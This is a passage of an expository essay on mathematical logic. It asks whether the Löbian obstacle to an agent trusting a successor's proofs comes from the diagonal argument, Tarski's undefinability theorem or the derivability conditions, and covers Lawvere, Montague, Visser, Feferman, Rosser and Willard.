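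Yanofsky concludes that there are no paradoxes, only limitations, and that a paradox arises when we ignore a limitation. All the examples show that "there will be trouble when things deal with their own properties". Yet the argument doesn't need the diagonal. Changing at least one entry in each row of the table is enough to produce a function that differs from every row, and Yanofsky proves a version of the theorem for such changes. Yanofsky asks whether self-reference plays a role in that case, but leaves the question open.

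### What Löb's theorem adds

The diagonal lemma nearly fits the scheme. Let the values be sentences, let f(A, B) be the sentence A(⌜B⌝), and let g take each sentence φ to C(⌜φ⌝) for a chosen formula C. The formula C(sub(x, x)) names h, so there should be a sentence that g leaves unchanged. "Unchanged" here means "provably equivalent", but g may take equivalent sentences to sentences that are not equivalent. For example, if C is "x = 2430" and 2430 is the code of "0 = 0", then g takes "0 = 0" to a true sentence and the equivalent "0 = 0 and 0 = 0" to a false one. Higuchi gives a similar example, and therefore proves the lemma directly from codes.

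This causes no problem for provability. If T proves that φ and χ are equivalent, then by necessitation and distribution it also proves that □φ and □χ are equivalent. So if g takes ψ to □ψ → φ, we can treat equivalent sentences as one value, and Lawvere's argument gives the sentence ψ that the proof of Löb's theorem starts from.

But that is only line 1 of the proof, and Löb's theorem depends on the other lines too. If we replace provability with another property, such as having an odd code, the diagonal lemma still gives a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if the code of ψ is odd, then φ". Every code is even under the coding used earlier, so T proves ψ. For the same reason, T proves "if the code of φ is odd, then φ" for every sentence φ. If Löb's theorem held for oddness, T would therefore prove every sentence. It doesn't hold, because oddness has nothing like necessitation. T proves ψ although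 the code of ψ is not odd, and nothing in Lawvere's theorem captures this difference between oddness and provability.

Higuchi makes much the same point about incompleteness. Even Gödel's first theorem takes more than the sentence G. To show that T does not prove G, one must assume that T is consistent. Higuchi's proof that T does not refute G also assumes that T proves no false sentence of the form "some number passes this test", for tests that a program can carry out. One does not get the second theorem "merely by renaming the endomorphism" (a map from something to itself, such as g) in Lawvere's theorem. Higuchi calls these additional steps "the mathematical substance of the application".

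### Using the diagonal argument twice

Ikeda (2026), in *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories*, nevertheless derives both the diagonal lemma and Löb's theorem from a single fixed-point theorem. This fixed-point theorem resembles Lawvere's but includes coding from the start. Roughly, it requires that things have codes, that one can combine two codes into the code of the combination, and that one can get from a code to the code of that code. The proof of the diagonal lemma uses all three to compute sub(k, k). The fixed-point theorem also requires that codes can serve as inputs to the things they code.

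The derivation uses the theorem twice, with different things in the same roles:

| | First application | Second application |
|---|---|---|
| Result | diagonal lemma | Löb's theorem |
| What has a code | formulas | provable implications |
| Getting a code | Gödel numbering | necessitation |
| Combining codes | computing a substitution | distribution over implication |
| Getting the code of a code | another computation | provable provability |
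| Fixed point | a sentence | a proof of φ |

The last three lines of the earlier proof of Löb's theorem show the second application. Line 9 is ψ, which is equivalent to □ψ → φ, so a proof of ψ also gives a way to derive φ from the fact that ψ has a proof. Line 10 states that fact, which we obtain by coding the proof just completed, and line 11 is φ. Just as the diagonal lemma applies a formula to its own code, these lines in effect apply a proof to its own code. This works only because the first application provided a sentence like ψ, whose proofs can take their own codes as input.

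Ikeda does not consider this a deep result. The construction records whether T proves an implication but not which proof it uses, so the second application amounts to an "elementary calculation" in the logic of □. The derivability conditions are also still premises. They look less like a miscellaneous list when understood as the conditions under which a system can code its own proofs, but T still has to meet them.

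According to Ikeda, Russell's paradox already contains the two steps. The first defines R as the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which makes the sentence "R is a member of R" equivalent to its own negation. The second derives a contradiction from this equivalence. The Liar has the same two steps, although the second is short and easy to miss. So the second diagonal step is not unique to Löb's theorem.

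### Theories that contain themselves

Ikeda builds on a more ambitious project, Ramesh's *Introspective Theories and Geminal Categories* (2023), which starts from introspective theories rather than from arithmetic or the derivability conditions. An *introspective theory* is a theory whose every model contains a further model of the same theory, together with a structure-preserving map from the outer model to the inner one. nLab, an online reference on category theory, describes it very roughly as "a category with an internal version of itself", a category being a collection of objects with maps between them. For Peano arithmetic, the internal version is the theory as it can be described in arithmetic through codes.

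For any object A, let □A be the object that represents the proofs or constructions of A in the internal version. Ramesh proves that every map from □A to A yields an element of A. If A is a sentence φ, such a map amounts to a proof of □φ → φ and an element of A to a proof of φ, so the result is Löb's theorem. Ramesh derives the theorem from the way the theory contains itself, whereas much of the earlier work included it in the definitions.

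Ramesh's proof starts without a counterpart of the sentence ψ, so it has to construct one. Ikeda's simplified version does this by applying the fixed-point theorem twice. The first application ranges over all the objects of the category and, for a given A, finds an object B that matches the object of coded maps from B to A. If A is a sentence φ, then B is a sentence equivalent to "T proves that this sentence implies φ". The elements of B can then serve as names for maps from B to A, which the diagonal argument needs. The second application produces the element of A. Ramesh calls this *bootstrapping* because one diagonal argument supplies the premise for the next.

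The proof assumes that the category has enough structure to describe a category inside itself, that the outer category can be coded in the inner one, and that there is a suitable map from the inner category to the version of itself that it contains. This map plays the role of provable provability. Since Ramesh's work is a doctoral dissertation and Ikeda's a master's thesis, neither has had the scrutiny of a textbook theorem. Ikeda's proof is simpler than Ramesh's but keeps its core idea, so it does not confirm the result independently.

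Löb's theorem does not depend on computability, which might have seemed a possible common source. The theorem holds even in one of Ramesh's examples that contains uncountable and uncomputable data, so it does not require that a program be able to list the axioms.

Ramesh also considers a wider class of theories, called *locally introspective*, in which □ meets the derivability conditions but Löb's theorem can fail. In the simplest case, □φ is read as φ itself, in a logic that has no diagonal lemma. The three conditions and □φ → φ then hold trivially, but many sentences remain unproved. Löb's theorem needs both the derivability conditions, which oddness lacks, and the diagonal sentence, which is missing under this reading of □.

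The truth schema in effect requires reading □φ as φ, which makes any theory with the diagonal lemma inconsistent. Suppose such a theory T has a predicate Tr for which it proves the whole schema. Since T proves that "φ is true" is equivalent to φ, truth meets all three derivability conditions, so Löb's theorem holds for Tr. But T also proves "if φ is true, then φ" for every φ, so it proves every φ and is inconsistent. This is Tarski's theorem in its syntactic form. Ramesh has a more general version, in which □ leaves every object and map unchanged. Under mild assumptions, Löb's theorem can then hold only in a category so trivial that all its objects are essentially the same.

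The best argument for a single source seems to be that a diagonal sentence and the derivability conditions together yield Tarski's theorem when applied to truth and the Löbian obstacle when applied to provability. The only difference is that, for provability, T can prove every instance of "if φ is provable, then φ" only if it is inconsistent, so a consistent T leaves most of them unproved.

### Does the shared scheme explain anything?

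Some of this work uses the shared scheme to prove new theorems, so the scheme seems to be more than a common language for describing known results. Ramesh shows that Löb's theorem has the same form as a principle of *guarded recursion*, a programming technique that lets a definition refer to its own result as long as it uses the result only at a later step. For example, a program can define an infinite list as 0 followed by the list itself, because it can produce the first item before it needs the rest. If □A stands for "an A that becomes available one step later", then a way of getting from □A to A defines an A. Ramesh argues that Peano arithmetic supports such definitions for objects of any kind, not just for sentences. Ikeda proves a counterpart of □(□φ → φ) → □φ, the form of Löb's theorem that T itself can state, for a class of self-describing categories.

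The more serious worry is that such schemes fit too many problems. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability*, put Gödel's first theorem and Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting in one framework. By Arrow's theorem, any ranked voting method that meets two fairness conditions either sometimes fails to produce an outcome or has a dictator, a voter whom the outcome never contradicts. Livson and Prokopenko treat an election as an expression and its outcome as the expression's code. But a formula can be recovered from its Gödel number, whereas an outcome loses most of the information about who voted for what, as they acknowledge. If this counts as self-reference, finding self-reference in two problems doesn't show that they have much in common.

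In *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness*, Luo and Xu (2026) relate Gödel's theorem to a much smaller case, in which someone has read only three of the four clauses in a formula about two statements, x and y. The three clauses are "x or y", "x or not y" and "not x or y", which can all hold only if x and y are both true. The whole formula can be true if the fourth clause repeats the first, but not if it is "not x or not y". The three clauses therefore leave undecided whether the formula can be true, as the theory T leaves the Gödel sentence G undecided. Luo and Xu show that Gödel's theorem and the smaller case both involve a statement that is true exactly when a reliable judge does not accept it. They add that the shared diagonal step needs further conditions in each case.

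The remedies are quite different. Reading the fourth clause settles the puzzle. An agent that reasons in T can also receive more information, such as the soundness schema for T, but it then reasons in T+1 and has the same problem there. So two problems can share a scheme, and we can still learn little from it about how to solve either one.

The same is true of Tarski's hierarchy. Separating the languages removes the name for h in Lawvere's table, since the formula "not true of its own code" moves to a higher language. The Löbian obstacle can't be avoided this way, because the formula for provability is an ordinary formula of arithmetic. Any theory strong enough to serve as T can express it, so h has a name, the sentence ψ exists, and the obstacle follows from the properties of provability. The diagonal argument therefore constructs a sentence in this case, whereas for truth it rules out a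 truth predicate within the same language.

The diagonal argument explains why both problems arise for languages that can describe themselves, but not why a solution to one should work for the other. Deriving one result from the other would connect them more closely, and the logician Albert Visser has derived the second incompleteness theorem from Tarski's theorem.

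## The view that Tarski's theorem is the source

Tarski's theorem is a formal version of the Liar argument, so if the Löbian obstacle follows from Tarski's theorem, all three trace back to the Liar. Part of that derivation is easy. A theorem that the American logician Richard Montague published in 1963 shows that an agent cannot trust *everything* it proves, and the proof is hardly longer than the Liar argument.

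### Montague's theorem

For the moment, let □ be any predicate, not necessarily one about proof. Suppose that whenever T proves φ, it also proves □φ (necessitation), and that T proves □φ → φ for every φ. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "not □" gives a sentence L, and T proves every line below.

1. L ↔ ¬□L, by the diagonal lemma.
2. □L → L, by the soundness schema for L.
3. ¬□L, because □L would give L by line 2, and L gives ¬□L by line 1.
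4. L, from 1 and 3.
5. □L, from 4 by necessitation.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, so T is inconsistent. Halbach and Horsten (2021), in *Self-Referential Gettier Sentences*, call this the Montague–Tarski paradox and regard it as a slight strengthening of the Liar. It is stronger because it assumes less. The Liar derivation used the truth schema in both directions. Here the soundness schema replaces "if φ is true, then φ", and necessitation, which applies only to sentences that T proves, replaces "if φ, then φ is true". Any predicate that satisfies the truth schema also meets Montague's conditions, so his theorem implies Tarski's. Montague's theorem also covers notions such as knowledge, for which nobody would accept "if φ, then someone knows φ".

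When □ means provability in T, L is Gödel's sentence G and necessitation holds, so a consistent T cannot prove every instance of the soundness schema. Since the derivation uses neither distribution over implication nor provable provability, the Liar's argument alone rules out complete self-trust.

Montague's argument does not exclude the partial trust that A1 needs, which is □S(x, y) → S(x, y) for sentences about two registers. The derivation uses the soundness schema only for L, and A1 does not need to trust A0 about L. Löb's theorem does exclude this partial trust, but its proof needs all three derivability conditions. The conditions beyond necessitation matter, because a variant of provability due to the logician J. Barkley Rosser obeys necessitation, and yet T can prove that 0 = 1 has no proof in Rosser's sense.

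### Repairs that work for knowledge

Montague's theorem is also a formal version of the paradox of the knower, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is not known by anyone". The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes three assumptions in place of necessitation for everything T proves: the theorems of arithmetic are knowable, whatever follows from knowable sentences is knowable, and the soundness schema for knowability is itself knowable. Repeating the reasoning of lines 1 to 4 with "it is knowable that" in front of each line then leads to line 5.

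This makes it easier to see how T+1, the theory that adds the soundness schema for T, stays consistent. If □ means provability in T, lines 1 to 4 can all be derived in T+1, so T+1 proves G. But the soundness schema is not a theorem of T, so we cannot repeat the reasoning with □ in front, and line 5 does not follow.

For knowledge, one can also choose to restrict necessitation. The logician John Myhill did this in 1960 by allowing the rule only for purely arithmetical sentences. L contains the knowledge predicate, so line 5 fails. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) describes another paradox that defeats Myhill's restriction and proposes a different restriction that is consistent with Peano arithmetic.

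Halbach and Horsten find necessitation implausible for knowledge in any case. They note that lines 1 to 4 require only that whatever is known is true. Anyone who follows these lines has a proof that L is true and that nobody knows L. Such a person can believe L with good justification, yet does not know it. L would then be a counterexample to the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief, like those the philosopher Edmund Gettier gave in 1963. Halbach and Horsten argue that the usual defence of necessitation relies on that definition, since it goes from having a proof of a sentence to believing it with justification, and then to knowing it.

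Another repair keeps the principles but applies them to fewer sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque showed in 1988 that the principles are consistent when applied only to "regular" sentences. These are translations from a logic in which one cannot construct sentences like L.

None of these repairs helps A1. Necessitation for provability is a fact about T, so nobody can choose to restrict it. Leaving out sentences like L does not help either, because S(5, 5) is completely regular. The proof of Löb's theorem needs an irregular sentence, ψ, but it applies only the derivability conditions to ψ, and these hold for every sentence. Halbach and Horsten doubt that a single solution exists for all the paradoxes about knowledge, necessity and similar notions, and expect a piecemeal approach to do better. The case of provability seems to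 support their view, because the derivation is the same as for knowledge but far fewer remedies are available.

### From undefinability to incompleteness

To derive the Löbian obstacle itself from Tarski's theorem, one has to go through incompleteness. Gödel's *first* incompleteness theorem, that T leaves some sentences undecided, is fairly easy to derive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives such an argument for first-order arithmetic, and the argument works for T in general. Suppose that T is ω-consistent and decides every sentence, so that for every φ it proves φ or ¬φ.

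If T proves φ, then it also proves □φ, so it proves □φ ↔ φ. If T does not prove φ, then it proves ¬φ. T also decides □φ, and it can't prove □φ without being ω-inconsistent, because no number codes a proof of φ. So T proves ¬□φ, and therefore again proves □φ ↔ φ. Provability would then satisfy the whole truth schema, which contradicts Tarski's theorem. Gödel knew about this connection, and he seems to have proved Tarski's theorem before Tarski did.

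Salehi (2017), in *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Gödel's Second Incompleteness*, derives both Tarski's theorem and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem from a single theorem, so Tarski's is not necessarily the more basic of the two. That single theorem concerns formulas ranked by how often they alternate between "there is a number" and "for every number". A Σₙ formula has n alternating blocks of these phrases, starting with "there is", followed by a condition that a program can check. A Πₙ formula is the same except that it starts with "for every".

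Salehi's theorem is that if a theory contains Peano arithmetic, proves only truths, and has axioms defined by a Σₙ formula, then it fails to prove some true Πₙ sentence. For n = 1 this is Gödel's first theorem, because Σ₁ formulas define exactly the sets a program can list. Taking every n together gives Tarski's theorem. If some formula defined truth, it would be Σₙ for some n, so the theory whose axioms are all the true sentences would fail to prove a true sentence. That is impossible, because every true sentence is an axiom of that theory. On this account, Tarski's theorem is Gödel's first theorem for theories whose axioms may be too complicated for any program to list.

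But the Löbian obstacle depends on the *second* incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem, and both depend on how much T can prove about its own proofs.

### Visser's derivation

In *From Tarski to Gödel*, Visser (2019) derives the second incompleteness theorem from Tarski's theorem without using self-reference anywhere else. He first gives the argument for Peano arithmetic (PA).

The argument uses Σ₁ sentences, which state that some number passes a test that a program can run. "Some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes" is one, and so is □φ, since a program can check whether a number codes a proof of φ.

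The argument also uses Leon Henkin's method for building a model of any consistent theory out of sentences. One goes through all sentences in a fixed order, accepting each sentence if it is consistent with the theory and everything accepted so far, and accepting its negation otherwise. Whenever one accepts "some number has the property A", one also accepts "c has the property A" for a new name c. The names then serve as the elements of a model in which the accepted sentences are true.

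Arithmetic can describe this procedure through codes. Let Acc(x) be the formula "the procedure for PA accepts the sentence with code x". PA can prove that the procedure yields a model of PA, provided that PA is consistent. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose, for a contradiction, that PA proves its own consistency.
2. Choose a set S of Σ₁ sentences that is consistent with PA and as large as possible, so that adding any further Σ₁ sentence would produce a contradiction. Let M be a model of PA in which all of S is true. No other Σ₁ sentence is true in M, because it would then have been consistent to add it to S.
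3. By the supposition, "PA is consistent" is true in M. Henkin's procedure therefore works inside M and yields another model of PA, M′. A sentence B is true in M′ exactly when Acc(⌜B⌝) is true in M.
4. M′ contains a copy of M, and any further elements of M′ come after that copy. If some element of M passes a test, its copy in M′ passes it too. So every sentence in S is true in M′ as well, and since S cannot be enlarged, no other Σ₁ sentence is. M and M′ therefore agree on all Σ₁ sentences.
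5. Because M′ is a model of PA, "PA is consistent" is also true in M′. Running the procedure inside M′ yields a third model, M″.
6. Each decision in the procedure depends on whether a proof of a contradiction exists, which is a Σ₁ question. M and M′ agree on those, so the procedure accepts the same sentences in both. M′ and M″ therefore agree on *every* sentence of arithmetic.
7. So B is true in M′ exactly when it is true in M″, and that is the case exactly when Acc(⌜B⌝) is true in M′.

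By line 7, every instance of Acc(⌜B⌝) ↔ B is true in M′. So PA together with the truth schema for Acc has a model and is consistent. But this theory is inconsistent by the syntactic form of Tarski's theorem, so the supposition in line 1 is false.

A truth predicate for an inner model normally describes only that model, which may be quite different from the outer one. But if PA could prove its own consistency, one could build an inner model twice, and the second time the inner and outer models would match. The inner model's truth predicate would then also be a truth predicate for the outer model.

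Visser points out that the argument requires only that PA and S together prove that PA is consistent. Every such S must therefore contain the false sentence "PA is inconsistent", since otherwise PA and S together would refute it. In the corresponding models, some "infinite" element beyond all the natural numbers codes a proof of 0 = 1, much as when ¬G is added to T. Henkin's procedure then has no consistent theory to start from, and the construction stops at line 3.

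### From the second theorem to Löb's

The rest of the chain is short. Löb's theorem follows from the second incompleteness theorem, as *Gödel II and Löb's theorem*, on the website LessWrong, shows by adding ¬φ to T:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.
2. Then T with the added axiom ¬φ proves ¬□φ.
3. If T plus ¬φ were inconsistent, T would prove φ, and T can prove this. So in T, ¬□φ implies that T plus ¬φ is consistent.
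4. From 2 and 3, T plus ¬φ proves its own consistency.
5. By the second incompleteness theorem, T plus ¬φ is inconsistent.
6. So T proves φ.

Logicians disagree about who discovered this argument. According to *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*, a discussion on the FOM mailing list, George Boolos and Craig Smoryński credited Kripke, while Torkel Franzén credited Georg Kreisel.

Line 5 applies the second theorem to T plus ¬φ rather than to T. Visser's general version allows this because it covers any theory whose axioms a program can list and that contains a certain weak arithmetic in some form.

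Suppose A1 could prove "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" without being able to prove the conjecture. Then T plus the negation of the conjecture would be consistent and would prove its own consistency. By Visser's argument, this theory would have a model in which some formula was a truth predicate for the whole language, which Tarski's theorem rules out. So even trusting A0 about a single sentence of arithmetic that A1 cannot prove conflicts with the undefinability of truth. This is the best case for treating Tarski's theorem as the source of the obstacle.

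### What the derivation takes for granted

Visser makes more modest claims. He wanted a different kind of proof because he finds it annoying to have "in essence just one kind of proof of a great theorem". With his derivation, the two theorems together need fewer self-referential arguments, but Tarski's theorem still needs one. He thinks nobody yet has a convincing proof of either theorem that avoids self-reference in his broad sense of the term.

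The logician Henryk Kotlarski came close with a proof about fast-growing functions, which Salehi also presents. Let F(x) be a number large enough that if a formula with code up to x holds of x and some number, it holds of x and some number below F(x). F eventually outgrows every function that arithmetic can define. If arithmetic could define truth, it could define F, and F would then have to outgrow itself, which is impossible.

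Visser has two reservations about this. Kotlarski's proof works only for a stronger truth schema, which also covers formulas with variables. Constructing a function that outgrows every function on a list is also arguably a diagonal argument, since F must exceed the function numbered n on every input from n onwards.

Visser would also have liked to trace every case of the second incompleteness theorem to one application of self-reference. He can reduce the versions of Tarski's theorem for different theories to a single case, but the reduction uses self-reference again, through the recursion theorem, which lets a definition refer to its own code.

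The derivation also depends on how proof is defined. Visser requires that a Σ₁ formula define the axioms, which is the standard way to describe axioms that a program can list. Without this requirement, the decisions in Henkin's procedure need not be Σ₁ questions, and their answers might differ between M and M′, so line 6 would fail. The logician Solomon Feferman gave a non-standard definition of the axioms of PA for which PA does prove that they are consistent. Tarski's theorem still holds with this definition, but the second incompleteness theorem fails, so Tarski's theorem cannot be the whole source of the obstacle.

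Provable provability is less clearly necessary. Visser gives two variants of his proof, and the one above avoids this condition by using the copy of M inside M′ in line 4. The other variant reaches line 4 by a shorter route, using PA's theorem that every true Σ₁ sentence has a proof. PA also proves that Henkin's procedure accepts everything that has a proof, so every Σ₁ sentence that is true in M is true in M′. Provable provability is a special case of the theorem about Σ₁ sentences. According to Salehi's 2017 paper, few books prove this theorem in full because the details are so technical. Avoiding the theorem is therefore useful, though the variant that avoids it needs other tools for theories much weaker than PA.

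This does not mean that the obstacle would survive if provable provability failed. Provable provability follows from the form of Löb's theorem that T can state, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. So, as Visser remarks, if a theory could carry out the variant that avoids the condition, the condition would follow. He leaves open how strong the theory would have to be.

The chain also relies on classical logic. Line 6 of the derivation of Löb's theorem goes from a refutation of ¬φ to φ, which is invalid in some weaker logics, and the direct proof of Löb's theorem has no such step. A longer chain with more assumptions seems unlikely to provide the more basic explanation. Conversely, Löb's theorem applied to truth yields the syntactic form of Tarski's theorem, so derivability alone does not show which of the two is the source.

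### Two hierarchies

Tarski's remedy for the Liar and the agents' descending chain look like the same construction, because a language's truth predicate and a theory's soundness schema both belong to the next level up.

The levels are related. Suppose T is PA, and we add a predicate for truth in arithmetic, with axioms such as "a conjunction is true if and only if both its parts are". If induction also applies to formulas with the new predicate, the resulting theory can prove that T's axioms are all true and that its rules of inference preserve truth. It can then prove, by induction on the length of proofs, that everything T proves is true. One step up in Tarski's hierarchy therefore gives the agent at least the soundness schema for T.

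But speakers and agents move through these levels in opposite directions. Someone who has made a statement in L₅ and wants to call it true can move up to L₆. Statements made in L₅ keep their meaning, and a further language is always available. An agent that reasons in T+5 could also adopt T+6, and could then approve a successor that reasons in T+5. But it would then be a stronger reasoner whose conclusions the original agent could not prove true, which is what it was supposed to avoid. An agent that makes only changes it can approve therefore has to move down the levels.

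The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a hierarchy of languages must have a lowest level to avoid paradox. Suppose the languages L₀, L₋₁, L₋₂, … continue downwards forever, and each has a truth predicate for all the languages below it. No sentence can then refer to itself, but Yablo's paradox still arises if each language contains a sentence stating that all such sentences in the languages below it are untrue. The ordinals ensure that the agents' chain has a lowest level too. This safeguard is harmless in Tarski's hierarchy, where ordinary arithmetic can serve as L₀, but it makes the agents' line of successors come to an end.

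Kripke's example of Nixon and Jones makes Tarski's levels look too strict, since they exclude remarks that are usually harmless. But if two agents' theories each prove the other's soundness schema, both theories are inconsistent, whatever else they prove. So the levels in the chain of theories are not too strict, and a cleverer scheme could not relax them.

### Adding a truth predicate

One might still hope to free the agent by giving it a better notion of truth. The natural candidate is Kripke's, which lets a language talk about the truth of its own sentences by leaving some of them without a truth value. Kripke constructs it in stages, starting with a predicate "true" that applies to nothing. Sentences that don't use the predicate, such as "0 = 0", receive their values first, then sentences about those, such as "'0 = 0' is true", and so on. Nixon's and Jones's remarks usually receive values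 once enough of their other remarks have, but the Liar never receives one.

As Weaver pointed out, neither this predicate nor Tarski's kind is enough, because Löb's theorem also applies to the enlarged theory. Call that theory T*. With Kripke's predicate, T* can discuss the truth of many sentences that themselves contain the word "true". But its axioms are still ones that a program can list, and "T* proves φ" is an ordinary formula of arithmetic that meets the derivability conditions. What the new axioms say about truth therefore makes no difference, as long as T* is consistent. (Some natural axioms for truth bring a further problem, since by a theorem of Vann McGee's they make the theory ω-inconsistent.)

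Kripke's construction deals with the Liar by leaving sentences like it without a truth value. In the registers example, A1 needs to trust A0 about the sentence S(5, 5), which doesn't contain the word "true" and receives the value "false" at the first stage. Since S(5, 5) is not like the Liar, a better treatment of Liar-like sentences cannot help A1 trust A0.

The failure of these repairs does not count against Tarski's theorem as the source. Tarski and Kripke both avoid the Liar without making truth definable in the sense Tarski's theorem rules out. No language in Tarski's hierarchy contains its own truth predicate, and Kripke's predicate does not satisfy the truth schema for every sentence. Visser's argument therefore applies to T* as it does to T, with Tarski's theorem for the enlarged language as its premise.

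## The view that the obstacle comes from how provability behaves

With Feferman's definition of the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), Tarski's theorem still holds but the second incompleteness theorem fails. This suggests that the Liar, Tarski's theorem and the Löbian obstacle all depend on the diagonal lemma, but that the obstacle also depends on how provability behaves, as described by the derivability conditions. If the view is right, there should be notions of proof that lack one of these conditions and let a theory prove its own consistency, while truth remains undefinable, and logicians have found several such notions.

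### Feferman's axioms

PA has infinitely many axioms, because induction needs a separate axiom for every formula. We can list them in the order of their codes. In 1960 Feferman added a test that an axiom must pass. *The Absorption Law, or How to Kreisel a Hilbert-Bernays-Löb* (2018) uses a version in which an ordinary axiom counts only if it belongs to some initial stretch of the list that does not prove 0 = 1. Since PA is consistent, every ordinary axiom passes. Let Fef(φ) be the sentence stating that φ has a proof from axioms that pass the test. Then Fef(φ) is true exactly when □φ is.

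PA can nevertheless prove ¬Fef(0 = 1):

1. Suppose there is a proof of 0 = 1 from axioms that pass the test.
2. It uses finitely many axioms. Let y be the one that comes last in the list.
3. Since y passes, some initial stretch that includes y does not prove 0 = 1.
4. But that stretch includes every axiom the proof uses, so it does prove 0 = 1, which is a contradiction.

The definition has consistency built into it, which looks like cheating, but PA can still prove, for each particular axiom of PA, that the axiom passes. It can do this because it proves the consistency of every finite part of itself. Visser (2017) points out in *What is Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* that, for each sentence, PA proves that the two definitions agree about it, but PA cannot prove that they agree about all sentences at once. If it could, it would also prove its consistency in the ordinary sense.

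Necessitation holds for Fef because an actual proof of φ uses particular axioms, and PA can prove that each of them passes. Distribution also holds, because two proofs can still be joined together. *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* (2026) credits Feferman with the further result that, for every Σ₁ sentence, PA proves that if the sentence is true, it has a proof of this kind.

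The missing condition is provable provability. For ordinary proof, this condition follows from the result about Σ₁ sentences, because □φ is a Σ₁ sentence. Fef(φ) is not, since it also states that certain axioms never lead to a contradiction, and no finite search can confirm that. The condition must fail for some φ, because otherwise Fef would meet all three conditions, Löb's theorem would apply to it, and PA could not prove ¬Fef(0 = 1).

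None of this affects Tarski's theorem, which concerns the language of arithmetic and doesn't involve provability. There is more than one alternative consistency statement. According to *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016), Feferman also gave a general method for altering a provability predicate to make its consistency statement strictly weaker or strictly stronger.

### Rosser's predicate

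Rosser's predicate, from 1936, leaves the axioms as they are. Let Ros(φ) mean that some number codes a proof of φ and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. A consistent theory never proves both φ and ¬φ, so Ros also picks out exactly the theorems. A program can run this test easily, unlike Feferman's, because once it has a proof of φ it only has to search the smaller numbers for a proof of ¬φ.

The proof of ¬Ros(0 = 1) in PA starts from an actual proof, with code p, that 0 is not 1. PA can verify that none of the finitely many numbers below p codes a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 would therefore have a larger code than p, so it would not count as a Rosser proof.

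Rosser's predicate obeys necessitation, so distribution or provable provability must fail. Which one fails depends on details such as the order in which the coding lists the proofs. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) reports that Bernardi and Montagna, and also Arai, constructed Rosser predicates that satisfy distribution, and that Arai constructed another that satisfies provable provability. A later Rosser predicate satisfies provable provability and a weaker form of distribution. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) constructs three Rosser predicates to find out which combinations of conditions are too weak to yield the theorem. No single condition is the source of the obstacle, because dropping either distribution or provable provability can be enough to avoid it.

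The three conditions don't define real provability, so they aren't grounds for dismissing both predicates as tricks. *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) calls a provability predicate "standard" when it meets them, but Visser notes that they let in predicates that have little to do with proof, such as one that applies to every sentence, and leave out some legitimate ones. *A note on derivability conditions* (2019) shows that they also aren't enough to prove the second incompleteness theorem as Gödel originally stated it, where consistency means that *some* formula has no proof.

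### What A1 would gain

Both predicates obey necessitation, so Montague's theorem applies to them, and PA cannot prove the whole soundness schema for either. But to build A0, A1 needs only the step from "A0 has proved that writing x and y leads to the goal" to "writing x and y leads to the goal".

PA can prove that step for Feferman's predicate. Let φ be any sentence whose negation is Σ₁, such as Goldbach's conjecture, which a search would refute if it were false.

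1. Suppose φ is false. Then ¬φ is a true Σ₁ sentence, so Fef(¬φ).
2. Suppose also that Fef(φ). Then by distribution Fef(0 = 1).
3. But PA proves ¬Fef(0 = 1).
4. So if Fef(φ), then φ.

PA can prove line 4 for Goldbach's conjecture without being able to prove the conjecture, which Löb's theorem rules out for □. The result about Σ₁ sentences also holds with variables, so the argument does too, and PA proves that for all x and y, if Fef(S(x, y)), then S(x, y).

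This doesn't allow A1 to build A0. By inspecting A0's program, A1 can establish that A0 acts only on ordinary proofs, so it knows □S(x, y). To use the new result, it would have to get from there to Fef(S(x, y)). If it could do that for S(5, 5), it could prove that S(5, 5) has no ordinary proof, and hence that PA is consistent. A0's designers might instead have A0 test each axiom before using it, but then A0 would have to confirm that a stretch of axioms never leads to a contradiction, and no program can do that by searching. They could also limit A0 to a fixed finite part of PA, which A1 can prove consistent, but A0 would then be weaker than A1, and the descending chain would begin again.

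Rosser's predicate has the opposite problem. A0 can run Rosser's test, and A1 can verify that it does. PA also proves ¬Ros(S(5, 5)), by the same argument as for 0 = 1. But that argument starts from a refutation of S(5, 5), so A1 would have to solve each case itself before trusting A0 about it. PA cannot prove the step for *every* sentence whose negation is Σ₁. Suppose it could, and take a sentence L equivalent to ¬Ros(L). Ros(L) is Σ₁ because a program can run Rosser's test, so the step would cover L, and PA would be inconsistent by Montague's argument. (For Feferman's predicate, the corresponding L lies outside the class, so no contradiction arises.) It remains open whether some Rosser predicate would work for a narrower class containing only sentences of the form "b leads to the goal".

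A1 must therefore choose between a notion of proof that it can trust and one that it can verify A0 uses. The argument about L applies to any predicate, not just Rosser's, that obeys necessitation and whose instances a search can confirm.

### Arithmetics that prove their own consistency

The computer scientist Dan Willard weakened the arithmetic instead of changing what counts as a proof from given axioms. His theories replace addition and multiplication as basic operations with subtraction and division, which never produce a number larger than the ones they start from. The theories can still express that z is the product of x and y, as the statement that z divided by x is exactly y, but they can't prove that every two numbers have a product. Willard then added an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from the axioms, including this one, and showed by ordinary mathematics that the resulting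 theory is consistent.

In the versions that can still prove that any two numbers have a sum, "follows" means "is provable by semantic tableaux", a proof method that does not allow intermediate lemmas. It proves the same theorems as the usual methods, but its proofs can be vastly longer. Visser remarks that the second incompleteness theorem does not generally hold for systems of this kind, and *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) also notes that consistency defined by tableaux behaves differently.

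The difficulty here is with the distribution condition. Joining a proof of φ → χ to a proof of φ gives a proof of χ that uses φ as a lemma. Without the lemma, the proof may be so long that the theory cannot prove that a number large enough to code it exists. Provable provability has a similar problem, because a proof that φ has a proof is normally longer than the proof of φ.

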